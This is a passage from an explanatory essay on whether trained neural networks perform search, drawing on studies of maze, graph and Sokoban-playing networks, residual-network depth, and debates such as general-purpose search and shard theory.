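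These proofs weaken Saparov and colleagues' broader conclusion in 2024 that transformers will not learn the search task with standard training. They do not overturn the experiments, because they assume simplified networks and carefully staged examples, which both make learning easier. The 2024 experiments used very small networks, some with vectors of only 16 numbers, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledged that much larger networks might behave differently. The experiments are weak evidence about what large language models can do when they write out long chains of reasoning.

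### Following a learned distance

A network can also find short paths without climbing or merging. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write the shortest path between two nodes in graphs of up to 10 nodes with two-way edges. One network reached 99.42 per cent accuracy on graphs that were not in its training data, and the researchers found no evidence of a traditional step-by-step algorithm.

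The network's first layer seems to assign each edge a position in an abstract space, where edges that are close in the graph are also close. In the second layer, some attention heads attend to the edges that touch the current node and others to the edges that touch the target. The network then appears to choose the next edge with the smallest distance to the target. Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that chooses edges the same way, using distances from a standard mathematical method, and it was 99.32 per cent accurate. This is similar to the network's accuracy, which makes their account plausible, but two different methods could be equally accurate.

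This resembles the rule that got stuck in the six-square maze, but that rule ignored walls when it measured distance. If distance were measured along the edges of the graph, the dead-end square would be far from the exit, and the same greedy rule would avoid it. If these distances were always exact, the network would never need to compare whole routes. But the network's distances are approximate, and it made mistakes more often when several routes had nearly the same length.

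### Maps in maze-solving networks

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained transformers with fewer than 10 million weights on mazes. Each prompt listed the connections between neighbouring squares in random order, then the start and the target. Linear probes could reconstruct most of the maze from the activity at the single token that marks the beginning of the path. In their best network, the probes were most accurate after the second of 12 layers.

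The same network often ignored the map. It had trained on full mazes of up to six by six squares, and on a sample of 256 mazes of each size it performed as follows:

| Measure | 6 × 6 mazes | 7 × 7 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Followed a legal route throughout | 84.0% | 29.7% |
| Followed the correct path exactly | 82.4% | 29.3% |
| Chose the first direction correctly | 86.7% | 60.2% |

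On the larger mazes, the network nearly always reached the target, but usually by going through walls. Sometimes it went into a dead end and then jumped to the target. A bag of heuristics could produce this behaviour if one group of rules favoured open connections, another favoured squares near the target, and the second sometimes outweighed the first. In the Manhattan network, by contrast, the signal for legal moves was much stronger than the signal for the target's direction.

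Ivanitskiy and colleagues also found that some networks performed well without a map that linear probes could read, although the very best networks had one. In their best network, the map and performance improved at about the same time during training. All of this evidence is correlational.

Spies and colleagues tested whether later networks used their maps. They studied two six-layer transformers with about 19 million weights each, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes. In the first layer, several attention heads copied the two squares of each connection to the semicolon after it in the prompt.

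The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the residual stream as a combination of a few features from a large set. In Terry, a single feature represented each connection. In Stan, one feature represented the specific connection and another was active for every connection. These features matched what the attention heads wrote, even though the researchers had found the two by different methods.

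Switching on the feature for a connection that was not in the maze could make the network include that connection in its route. Switching off the feature for a real connection worked less well. In Stan, adding connections by switching on their features changed the route as intended in 35 per cent of cases, even though Stan failed when the prompt listed more connections than any prompt in its training data. Unlike the forced detours in Manhattan, these edits changed the network's map itself. The route could adapt to the changed map, which is good evidence that the network works out its route from the map.

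The edits do not show that the network searches by comparing whole routes, because it could also produce a new route after such an edit by merging sets of reachable squares or following a learned distance. Backward chaining alone would not solve these mazes, because their connections have no direction and a path traced back from the target can fork. The network therefore needs some way to choose between branches, but neither maze study traced how it does so.

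## Planning in Sokoban

Researchers have traced how a network chooses between branching paths in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, provided that the square behind the box is free. The player cannot pull boxes. A box pushed into a corner that isn't a target is stuck there, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. A box against a wall can only slide along it. Even a push that brings one box closer to its target may block the way for another. *Looped Actor* (2026), a paper on networks that repeat their layers, gives these dead ends as the reason the game requires planning several steps ahead.

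### A network with no planner built in

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in tree search or a module for simulating future positions, which some earlier systems had. They trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network acts, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. They gave it no example solutions and no program for predicting what a push would do.

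The design is called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version most later studies use has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation per move. Each run is called a tick. The network keeps its internal activity from one move to the next. Each layer stores 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board.

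The layers update these grids with kernels, small tables of weights used to compute a square's new value from the old values of that square and its eight neighbours. The network applies the same kernel at every square, so a rule learned in one corner of the board works everywhere, unlike the Othello neuron that responded only to a move on A4. Information mostly spreads one square at a time, though each square also receives averages and maxima taken over the whole board.

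After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 84 per cent for a system with a built-in simulator. These levels had four boxes, and the network's performance fell by only 3.5 per cent when Guez and colleagues tested it on levels with seven.

They also held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, which gave it more computation but no new information. It then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium levels, which a weaker network had repeatedly failed to solve. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4.7 per cent rise in the solve rate when the network receives the first position ten times before acting. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports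 the same rise with six extra steps and a slight decline beyond 16.

Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, so this improvement counted as evidence of planning. But finding out whether the network used the extra time to work on a plan would require examining its internal activity.

### Reading the plan from each square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained their own DRC and looked for two pieces of information about every square:

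- **Agent approach direction.** The direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction.** The direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

A linear probe could read both from the 32 numbers that a layer stores at the square. Adding the numbers from neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores this information locally. Probes that received only the picture of the board did far worse, so the probes probably weren't solving the puzzles themselves.

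The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues then kept the agent still for five steps and read the plan after each of the 15 ticks. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the plan matched the agent's later behaviour more closely as the ticks passed.

In individual levels, some routes grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several grew at once. Bush and colleagues compared this with bidirectional search, which works from both ends until the two searches meet. In other examples, a longer route replaced an obvious but blocked one, or two boxes swapped targets. These cases suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they are selected examples and do not show how.

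To test whether the agent uses the plan, they built levels with a short and a long route and edited the activity at certain squares:

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w(k)

where g(x, y) is the activity at a square and w(k) is the probe's direction for an answer k, such as "never" or "down". They wrote "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction on the first square of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with edits of a similar size along random directions:

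| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. This is better evidence of planning than if the edits had specified every move. However, the levels were simple, and the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

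Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used this study to test AI research agents. The agents were given a trained DRC, but not the study's paper or internet access. On average, they recovered 8.33 of the study's 11 findings. They did best on the probes and did not find that the network plans from both ends. Chung also worked on the original study, so this is not a fully independent replication.

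### What the agent does with extra time

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tested a separately trained DRC on harder levels. Their probe for box pushes predicted at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps before they happened. On levels that the agent could solve only with extra time, without that time it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Waiting apparently lets the agent extend its plan far enough to detect that an attractive first push would block something else.

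The agent also gains time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward by 0.1 points. Most of these circles begin within the first five steps, and the plan is worse than usual when they begin. On hard levels, the plan's score for predicting later pushes was 51 per cent at the start of a circle, compared with 68 per cent at similar times in other episodes. During the circles, the plan improved about 60 per cent faster per step than it did outside them.

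Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of its early circles. When a wait of the same length replaced a circle, the agent followed the same path for at least 30 more steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. So most circles give the agent more time to compute, though a few may be accidents.

Recurrence lets a network spread its planning over several moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found that recurrent Sokoban networks performed best with two to four layers, while networks with no memory between moves benefited from more layers. The four-layer network began with more complete plans, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves. Networks can also plan without recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) could read long plans from a network without memory, which had to recompute them at every move.

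### The channels that store the path

The 2025 study found that individual channels held the plan, so probes were unnecessary. For example, one channel has a high value on each square from which the agent will push a box to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels: 20 for box movement, 10 for agent movement, and 29 that combine directions. Most of the others represent targets or the next action, or have no clear meaning.

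Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves it to a short-term one.

To check these labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, while still letting the channels respond to the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this gap, because erasing 37 of them, chosen at random, still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

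They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels succeeded in 86.3 per cent of cases, slightly more than the 82.5 per cent they had achieved with probes. Editing the agent channels succeeded in 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for probes. Agent-channel edits succeeded less often than box-channel edits partly because the agent channels have no influence while the agent is pushing a box. These scores are generous, because an edit counted as a success if it could produce any of the alternative actions. When the 2024 study averaged over the alternatives instead, its box probe succeeded in only 49.3 per cent of cases.

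### How kernels extend a path

The network begins a plan by marking pushes next to boxes and targets. Kernels then extend these marks. In a simplified version, let right(x, y) be the strength of the plan to push a box right from column x and row y, counting rows from the top. At each update:

right(x, y) gains a × right(x − 1, y)

down(x, y) gains b × right(x − 1, y)

right(x, y) gains a × right(x + 1, y)

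The first line extends a path forward. A push right from the previous square brings the box to (x, y), where it can continue right. The second line lets the path turn downward instead. The third extends a path backward from a target. If the plan is to push right from the next square, a push right from (x, y) will bring the box there. Similar kernels cover the other directions. The weight a is larger than b, so the network tends to extend paths in a straight line and turns them mainly when they can't continue.

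Each line is a heuristic, since continuing to the right is often wrong. But together the lines contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box will be after each push. Other weights add negative values near walls and targets, which stop a path from running into a wall or past its target.

### One plan from start to finish

An invented level can illustrate the process. An outer wall encloses a room of five rows and five columns. The box is in the second row and second column, the target is in the bottom right corner, and a two-by-two block of wall lies between them. The box can go around the block by an upper or a lower route, each taking six pushes. The squares on the upper route are A, B, C, D, E, F and T, and those on the lower route are A, G, H, I, J, K and T, where A is the box's starting square and T is the target. The upper route turns at D and the lower route at I.

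| Stage | Upper route | Lower route |
|---|---|---|
| First marks | Right at A; down at F | Down at A; right at K |
| After one extension | Right at A, B; down at E, F | Down at A, G; right at J, K |
| After two extensions | Right at A, B, C; down at D, E, F | Down at A, G, H; right at I, J, K |

On the upper route, the mark at A spreads to B and then C, while the mark at F spreads back to E and then D. Pushing the box right from C brings it to D, where the plan is already to push down, so the two halves have joined. The wall beyond D suppresses any plan to continue right. The same happens on the lower route with the directions exchanged. The table leaves out side branches and the agent's walking.

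The box now has two complete routes, but the agent can push it in only one direction. The short-term channels compete at each square, with each direction strengthening itself and weakening the others. Suppose that r and d are the strengths of "right" and "down" at A, and that each update changes them to

r′ = 1.5r − 0.5d

d′ = 1.5d − 0.5r

Subtracting the first line from the second gives d′ − r′ = 2(d − r), so the difference between d and r doubles with every update. If r starts at 0.9 and d at 1.1, they reach −0.6 and 2.6 after four updates. The network then pushes the box down, and the negative value at A weakens the rest of the upper route.

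Taufeeque and colleagues observed this kind of competition in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were visible within the first step, but "down" won at the box's square by the end of the second because its channels reinforce themselves slightly more than those for "right". When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They found similar extension kernels in four other networks they trained from different random starting weights, most of which also had the same pattern of competition.

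### Dead ends and long paths

The same kernels let the network abandon a path. In one large level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight up, because the kernels extend a path straight more strongly than they turn it. It then hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The channel became strongly negative there, and the kernels spread the negative value back along the path. This weakened the choice at the junction until the other branch could grow and connect to the box.

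To test this explanation, the researchers changed the negative values at the second wall to positive ones. The network then planned a route through the wall. They made similar changes in 512 levels, at places where part of a plan had faded beside a negative value. The change stopped the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels but 48.9 per cent for short-term ones, where negative values also come from the competition between directions.

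The mechanism has a limited range. The 2024 study built zigzag levels of increasing size, which are easy to understand but need long paths. The network solved levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, no matter how much time it had. The later study found that the activity representing the plan faded with distance, and that multiplying certain kernels by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. So the network already had the right rules for these larger levels, but its signal was too weak. Larger multipliers could make the activity chaotic.

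### How much of the definition of search it meets

Each kernel applies a local rule at every square. No single kernel contains a route or compares two routes, but applying the rules repeatedly produces candidate routes, removes blocked ones and selects one of the rest. This meets most of the definition of search. The Manhattan compass, by contrast, only favoured streets that led roughly towards the destination.

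It is less clear whether the network compares routes by a criterion. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the strength of a path's activity works somewhat like a value function, which estimates future reward. Targets add positive activity, obstacles add negative activity, and the network follows the path with the stronger activity. But each step reduces the agent's reward, so an accurate estimate should be lower for a longer route. The path channels do not represent length this way. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect first.

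The researchers separated the effect of a route's length from that of how soon it reached the target by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer route, because the activity along that route was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter one. The network therefore favoured whichever route connected sooner or more strongly, rather than comparing their lengths and choosing the shorter.

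The same group had concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They had found no sign that it held several plans at once and no value for each plan, and the extra time a level needed did not track the number of positions examined by A\*, a standard search program. The 2025 study answers the first objection by showing two routes active together, but it doesn't fully answer the second. A\* is also a weak comparison for a network that extends many paths in parallel.

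The 2025 paper nevertheless presents the DRC as an example of a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. Their definition requires an explicitly represented objective. Path strength may count as one if any internal quantity used to choose between plans is enough. But it combines progress towards a target with a preference for straight lines and small biases towards some directions, so it is at best a rough stand-in for the reward.

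It is also unclear how far the network predicts the consequences of a whole plan. A conventional search program works out the whole board after each push, while the path channels record pushes on individual squares and only coarsely separate near moves from distant ones. In one level from the 2024 study, the agent kept trying to put two boxes onto the same target. But the network takes some later consequences into account. When researchers edited the plan so that a box would be pushed against a wall, the network often resisted the edit if the box would later need to leave that wall.

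Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. This is an important part of its planning, because the order in which the agent moves the boxes often determines whether a level can be solved. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

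## How local rules can add up to search

Each Sokoban kernel applies a simple rule at every square, and together the kernels find routes around walls. A grid small enough to check by hand shows how such rules can function as a search.

### Shortest paths on a four-by-four grid

Take a grid of four rows and four columns in which four squares are walls. The goal is in the bottom right corner. A traveller starts in the same row, two squares to the left, with a wall in between. Each open square stores one number, its estimated distance from the goal. The goal's number is always 0. All the others start as "unknown", which counts as larger than any number. In each round, every open square except the goal applies the same rule at the same time:

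new number = 1 + lowest number among the open neighbouring squares

After the first round, only the square above the goal has a number, which is 1. In the second round, the square above that one gets a 2. After ten rounds, every open square has its number:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 7 | wall | wall | 2 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 9 | wall | 1 |
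| Row 4 | 9 | 10 (start) | wall | 0 (goal) |

These numbers are the exact lengths of the shortest paths. A square k steps from the goal has a neighbour k − 1 steps away and none closer, so it gets the right number in round k and keeps it. To reach the goal, the traveller only has to keep moving to the neighbour with the lowest number. If the numbers were instead distances that ignored the walls, the traveller would end up going back and forth near the start.

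The grid as a whole gives the same answers as breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores outwards one step at a time, even though no square stores a route or has information about walls beyond its own neighbours. The grid also compares routes. If someone opens the wall next to the goal and reruns the rule from scratch, the square in row 2, column 1 has two routes to the goal, of five and seven steps, and its number becomes 5.

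### Three ingredients

This mechanism depends first on a shared state that the rules both write to and read from. If the squares could not use one another's numbers, each would have only its own position and surroundings to use, and could hardly do better than the straight-line rule. In a transformer, the residual stream can serve as this shared state. But a neuron in the last layer that only makes an answer more or less likely produces nothing that other rules can use.

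The second ingredient is repetition, because one round of the rule gives a number to only one square. A network can repeat a rule by running the same layers again, as the Sokoban network does, or by learning copies of the rule in successive layers. Leela has piece-movement heads in several layers, so one head could build on another's result. By contrast, the goal compass in the Manhattan network points to the destination without any known process of working outwards from it.

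Finally, the mechanism has to select among results. In the grid, the rule does this at every square in every round by taking the lowest of the neighbours' numbers. If it took their average instead, each number would settle at the average time a traveller moving at random would need to reach the goal. Following the lowest numbers would still lead to the goal, but not always by the shortest path. For example, suppose that a start has one route of two steps and another of three, and that a dead end three squares long branches off the middle square of the shorter route. The first square gets 8.8 on the shorter route and 8.4 on the longer one, so the traveller takes the longer route. The mechanism also has to select on the right quantity, which here is the number of steps left.

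### Adding rules and chaining them

In the simplest bag of heuristics, each rule reads the input and adds its push to the output without using the results of other rules. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, give a formula for what such adding can achieve. They trained small attention networks to find the two examples most similar to a new one and average their labels. In their simplified design, each layer makes its own prediction from the same examples, and the output is the average of the predictions. With L layers, the error is

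error = C + (A − C) / L

where A is the average squared error of one layer's prediction and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. If A is 10 and C is 4, ten layers bring the error down to 4.6 and a hundred layers to 4.06, but no number of layers brings it below 4. Averaging cancels the mistakes that differ between layers and leaves the ones they share.

Averaging a hundred straight-line estimates of distance would give a stable number, but a traveller who relied on it would still walk into the dead end, because every estimate ignores walls. Adding the outputs of many rules works well when each rule can compute its part of the answer from the input alone, as when a neuron in an arithmetic model responds to a last digit, but badly when the right answer depends on an intermediate result that no single rule can compute.

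Chaining supplies those intermediate results, and it can save a great deal. On a large open grid, a traveller who never turns straight back has three options at each step. The number of different lines of six steps is therefore

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 729

A bag with a separate rule for each six-step line would need 729 rules, while the distance rule needs six rounds. For twelve steps, there are 531,441 lines, and the distance rule needs twelve rounds. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of chaining, because one heuristic can cover many lines at once and each round updates every square. But each extra step triples the number of lines and adds only one round.

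### When the saving fails

The saving depends on different lines reaching the same square. The 729 lines of six steps end on at most 49 different squares, so one number per square summarizes many lines. In a tree where every branch splits into three, lines never meet again once they split. Six rounds are still enough, but the rule has to store a number at each of the 1,092 nodes below the root. Chess is closer to the tree, although different move orders sometimes lead to the same position.

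The saving also shrinks when a square's number depends on more than its location. In Sokoban, the distance to a solution depends on where all the boxes are. A room with 50 open squares, four identical boxes and one player has about 10.6 million possible arrangements. An exact distance rule would need a number for each one, far more than the Sokoban network can store. The network instead marks squares separately, which takes much less storage but can miss conflicts between boxes.

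A fixed number of layers also limits how far the search can reach. If one layer carries out one round, a network with six layers gives correct numbers to squares up to six steps from the goal and leaves the start in the example as "unknown". Merging ever longer stretches of path, as some of the graph networks do, doubles the reach with each layer, so four merges would be enough to reach the start. But this requires distances between pairs of squares, up to 144 numbers for the 12 open squares instead of 12. A network that writes down intermediate results can also continue its rounds in later passes.

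### The case that depth mostly adds

A network with many layers doesn't necessarily chain its rules. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, argued that a deep network with a residual stream is best seen as "a collection of many paths, instead of a single ultra-deep network". An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs are combined, usually by averaging or voting.

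Their networks classified images, and each module added its output to its input. With two modules f and g, an input x becomes

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

If g is linear, this splits into four terms:

x + f(x) + g(x) + g(f(x))

Each term is one path through the network, and only the last path runs through both modules in sequence. A network with n modules has 2ⁿ paths, most of which skip about half the modules.

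The experiments supported this picture. Deleting any single layer from an ordinary 15-layer network without a residual stream reduced its accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 modules, deleting one module usually made no noticeable difference, and deleting more of them or shuffling their order raised the error smoothly. During training, almost all of the signal that adjusts the weights came through paths of between 5 and 17 modules. Veit and colleagues then trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen modules at a time, so that its paths had about these lengths. It misclassified 5.96 per cent of images, compared with 6.10 per cent for the normally trained network.

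*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reported that a 14-layer network with ten modules side by side in each block had an error of 6.42 per cent. Two 110-layer networks with the same number of weights had errors of 6.61 and 6.37 per cent. *On residual network depth* (2025) cites a similar result, in which a wide and fairly shallow network outperformed a very deep and thin one.

The first objections came in the reviews that NIPS published with the paper in 2016. One reviewer pointed out that the split into paths is exact only if the modules are linear, which they are not. Another offered a simpler explanation for the deletion results, that each module's output is small compared with the sum. A third accepted that the networks "behave like" ensembles but complained that the paper never defined "ensemble".

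The grid suggests the further objection that robustness to deletion and shuffling can't distinguish an ensemble from one rule applied many times. All ten rounds apply the same rule, so deleting one leaves 11 of the 12 open squares with the right number, and shuffling the rounds changes nothing. Yet every number except the goal's 0 depends on a chain.

If a language model repeats a rule until it reaches the answer, it should finish easy problems in early layers and use more layers for hard ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 and did not find it. The models did not rely more on later layers for mathematics problems rated as harder, or for questions that required more steps of reasoning. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely changed what later layers computed, though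 it still made the final answer worse. When a shallow Qwen model was compared with a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same work over more layers.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that most layers reduce error by averaging rather than by building on one another. For 99.6 per cent of tokens in the language model Pythia-410m, the middle layers each changed the residual stream by a similar small amount, with no sign that processing finished early. In a fit to about 200 training results from another family of models, the part of the loss that depended on depth fell in inverse proportion to depth raised to the power 1.2 ± 0.3. Averaging many similar but imperfect layers would give a power of 1, but other mechanisms can too.

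This is good evidence about ordinary text in a single pass, but weaker evidence about planning. Few tokens in ordinary text require a plan, so a chain that mattered only for those would hardly affect the averages. Csordás and colleagues ran most of their tests on only ten problems at a time and also found some mechanisms that span several layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first and last layers may work differently from those in the middle. Neither study examined networks trained to find routes, in which researchers have directly traced chains of several steps.

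### Pressure towards general-purpose search

If chaining saves so much, training might favour it. John Wentworth makes this case in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that achieves the goal or scores well on it. Such a process is retargetable, meaning a different goal produces a suitably different plan. The grid is retargetable in a small way, because moving the 0 to another square changes all the other numbers to match.

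In Wentworth's view, heuristics are parts of a search rather than an alternative to it. He thinks that many people reject the idea of search in trained networks because they picture something too crude, a program that lists complete plans and discards the bad ones. Even A\*, he points out, is less crude than that. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and uses heuristics to decide which of them to extend, rather than listing complete routes. A general way to produce a heuristic is to ignore some of the constraints. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which works for many different starts and goals in the same maze.

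Wentworth argues that training favours search because search is compact. When a mechanism needs fewer weights, more of the other weights can take any value, so the mechanism occupies a larger share of all possible settings and training is more likely to find it. In an invented example where each weight that matters must fall within a tenth of its range, a mechanism that depends on three weights occupies a thousandth of the space, while one that depends on six occupies a millionth. If the training problems are also varied, a network does best with what Wentworth calls "a smaller number of more general pieces". Search also breaks problems into smaller problems of the same kind, so a single retargetable procedure can solve them all.

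In the comments on Wentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov disputed the step about compactness. He argued that training favours small weights, which is not the same as favouring a short description. He also noted that people can shrink a model like GPT-3 only about twofold before it gets dramatically worse, so most of its weights seem to matter. Lucius Bushnaq replied that even half the directions in weight space being free would make a very large region, and that he had some mathematics suggesting the two kinds of simplicity may be nearly equivalent. Vendrov still said the post had moved him substantially towards expecting search like A\* inside trained networks.

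Vendrov's other objection seems stronger to me than it may first appear.

He argued that reusing one procedure on smaller problems favours search only in recurrent networks, which can run the same weights again. A transformer has to learn a separate copy of the rule for each layer. Six copies are still far fewer than 729 separate rules, so training would favour search if it required all 729 lines. If five familiar lines covered nearly every training problem, five special rules would take less capacity than six copies of a general one. The pressure that Wentworth describes therefore depends on how varied the problems are, which fits the results from Manhattan and from the graph networks.

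Thane Ruthenis added that the world is varied enough that agents often face situations for which they could not have memorized a response. If failure in those situations is fatal, there is direct pressure towards generality. Oliver Sourbut thought the definition too broad, because it also covers the standard formula for fitting a line to data, which takes in a problem and returns the best solution without comparing proposals. He would reserve the word "search" for processes that do compare them. The grid meets his standard, because every square compares its neighbours' numbers.

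### Plans that grow out of context-bound influences

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, starts from heuristics rather than search. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre CHAI, describes human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards. A shard forms when rewards strengthen whatever led to them. If a friend's smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that preceded it, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a shard that favours friendship in similar situations.

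In its simplest form, a shard is a heuristic, such as a child's tendency to reach for a lollipop when she sees one. A shard can contribute to planning once the learner also has a world model. If the model predicts that opening a cupboard will reveal a lollipop, the same shard can respond to the predicted lollipop and favour opening the cupboard. Planning would then need no separate search module, because the world model would supply possible futures and the shards would select among them. *Shard Theory*, a wiki page on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that shards in large networks may be sophisticated enough to resemble parties in a negotiation.

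ErisApprentice (2024) objects in *Shard Theory* that shard theory resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a cue with a reward, but leaves out top-down influences. A general belief might change how a person values many things at once, so values would be less tied to particular contexts than the theory suggests.

Leela offers a partial parallel, since its preference for safety and its look-ahead both influence the same choice, and either can determine it. This shows that such influences can compete inside a network, but not that the look-ahead developed from simpler preferences. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Turner suggested "general-purpose planning" as a better name because "search" makes people think of particular algorithms. So the two positions disagree more about where the criterion comes from than about whether networks can plan. Wentworth expects a procedure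 that accepts any goal, while shard theory predicts many influences that each apply in some contexts.

### Algorithms as lists of rules

Another view denies that a long list of local rules is the opposite of an algorithm. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* compared the network with a fast circuit for addition. When people add numbers on paper, they work from right to left and carry as they go. A parallel circuit can work out all the carries at once, using rules of this kind:

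a place receives a carry if the digits in some lower place add up to at least 10, and the digits in every place between them add up to at least 9

In 347 + 458, the units add up to 15 and the tens to 9, so the hundreds receive a carry and the answer is 805. In general, a place receives a carry if the digits in some lower place add up to 10 or more and those in every place between add up to 9. For eight-digit numbers, this rule expands into 36 separate rules, one for each pair of a place where a carry starts and a place it can reach. Anyone who found those 36 rules inside a network, in no particular order, might call them a bag of heuristics, even though they are always right and all follow from one general rule.

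A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so longer inputs need a different circuit. Computer scientists call a family of circuits uniform if a single program can generate all of them. The commenter therefore proposed that an algorithm, in this setting, is "a finite description of a fast parallel circuit for every size". If a short description is enough to generate Othello-GPT's rules, the rules may be an algorithm in parallel form.

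The proposal works well for the patterns that make a move legal, since a few lines of code could list them. It is less convincing for the rules that update the board, because the one rule that researchers traced in full ignores the colours of the discs. Even if the full list of rules has a short description, the network may not use it. A network that learns each rule separately would have no rule for a square where training never placed a disc. The Sokoban network avoids this problem because its kernels apply the same weights everywhere. A short description is therefore a reason to call a complete list of rules an algorithm, but it does not ensure that training will complete the list.

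### Whether a good enough approximation is search

Some researchers doubt that there is a sharp line between search and heuristics. Beren's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* distinguishes direct optimization, which looks for a good answer to the current problem, from amortized optimization, which learns during training to map problems to answers. A commentary on the post treats these as two ends of a spectrum and describes hybrids such as AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in which learned judgement narrows the search and the search supplies better training data. *Searching for Search* goes further and argues that nobody has a clear idea of what "search" covers.

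An approximation of search may be good enough to count as search, depending on which problems it has to handle. A ten-by-ten grid in which any square may be a wall has about 10³⁰ layouts, far too many to store. A network that found shortest paths on all of them would have to compute each path from the layout, which could reasonably be called search. But if walls are sparse, the straight-line rule also solves most layouts, without searching. Three kinds of change to the problems are especially informative.

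Changing the goal can show whether a network has stored a set of distances or learned a rule that computes them. A network could memorize the ten numbers on the route in the example and guide the traveller perfectly, but those numbers would be useless if the goal moved. The distance rule would still work once the 0 was moved to the new goal. This test is hard to apply to chess networks, because the goal is always to win and is never an input that researchers can change. In Manhattan, the destination is an input, but following a compass to a new destination works as well as searching for a route unless the streets force a detour.

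Small errors matter more on longer routes. If a network chooses the right step 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 94 per cent of routes of six steps but only 37 per cent of routes of 100 steps. Some errors don't change the route, though. If every square added 1.1 instead of 1, the numbers would all be too high, but their order would stay the same. An error that affected only some kinds of square could reverse the order. More rounds or a stronger signal should help a search that fails only at long distances, as strengthening the kernels did in Sokoban.

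Even the exact rule can fail when a new obstacle appears. If a wall closes the only route after the numbers in the grid have settled, each square on the cut-off side keeps updating from its neighbours' outdated numbers, so the numbers there climb a little at a time and never stop. Starting again from "unknown" fixes this, because the cut-off squares then stay unknown. A network that keeps its activity from one move to the next therefore needs some way to cancel a failed plan, as the Sokoban network does when negative values spread back from a dead end.

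An approximation that passes all three tests over a stated range of problems should be called search within that range. If it passes only on familiar problems, calling it search would mislead people about how it behaves when the goal, the distance or the walls change.

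## Whether search appears at an identifiable point in training

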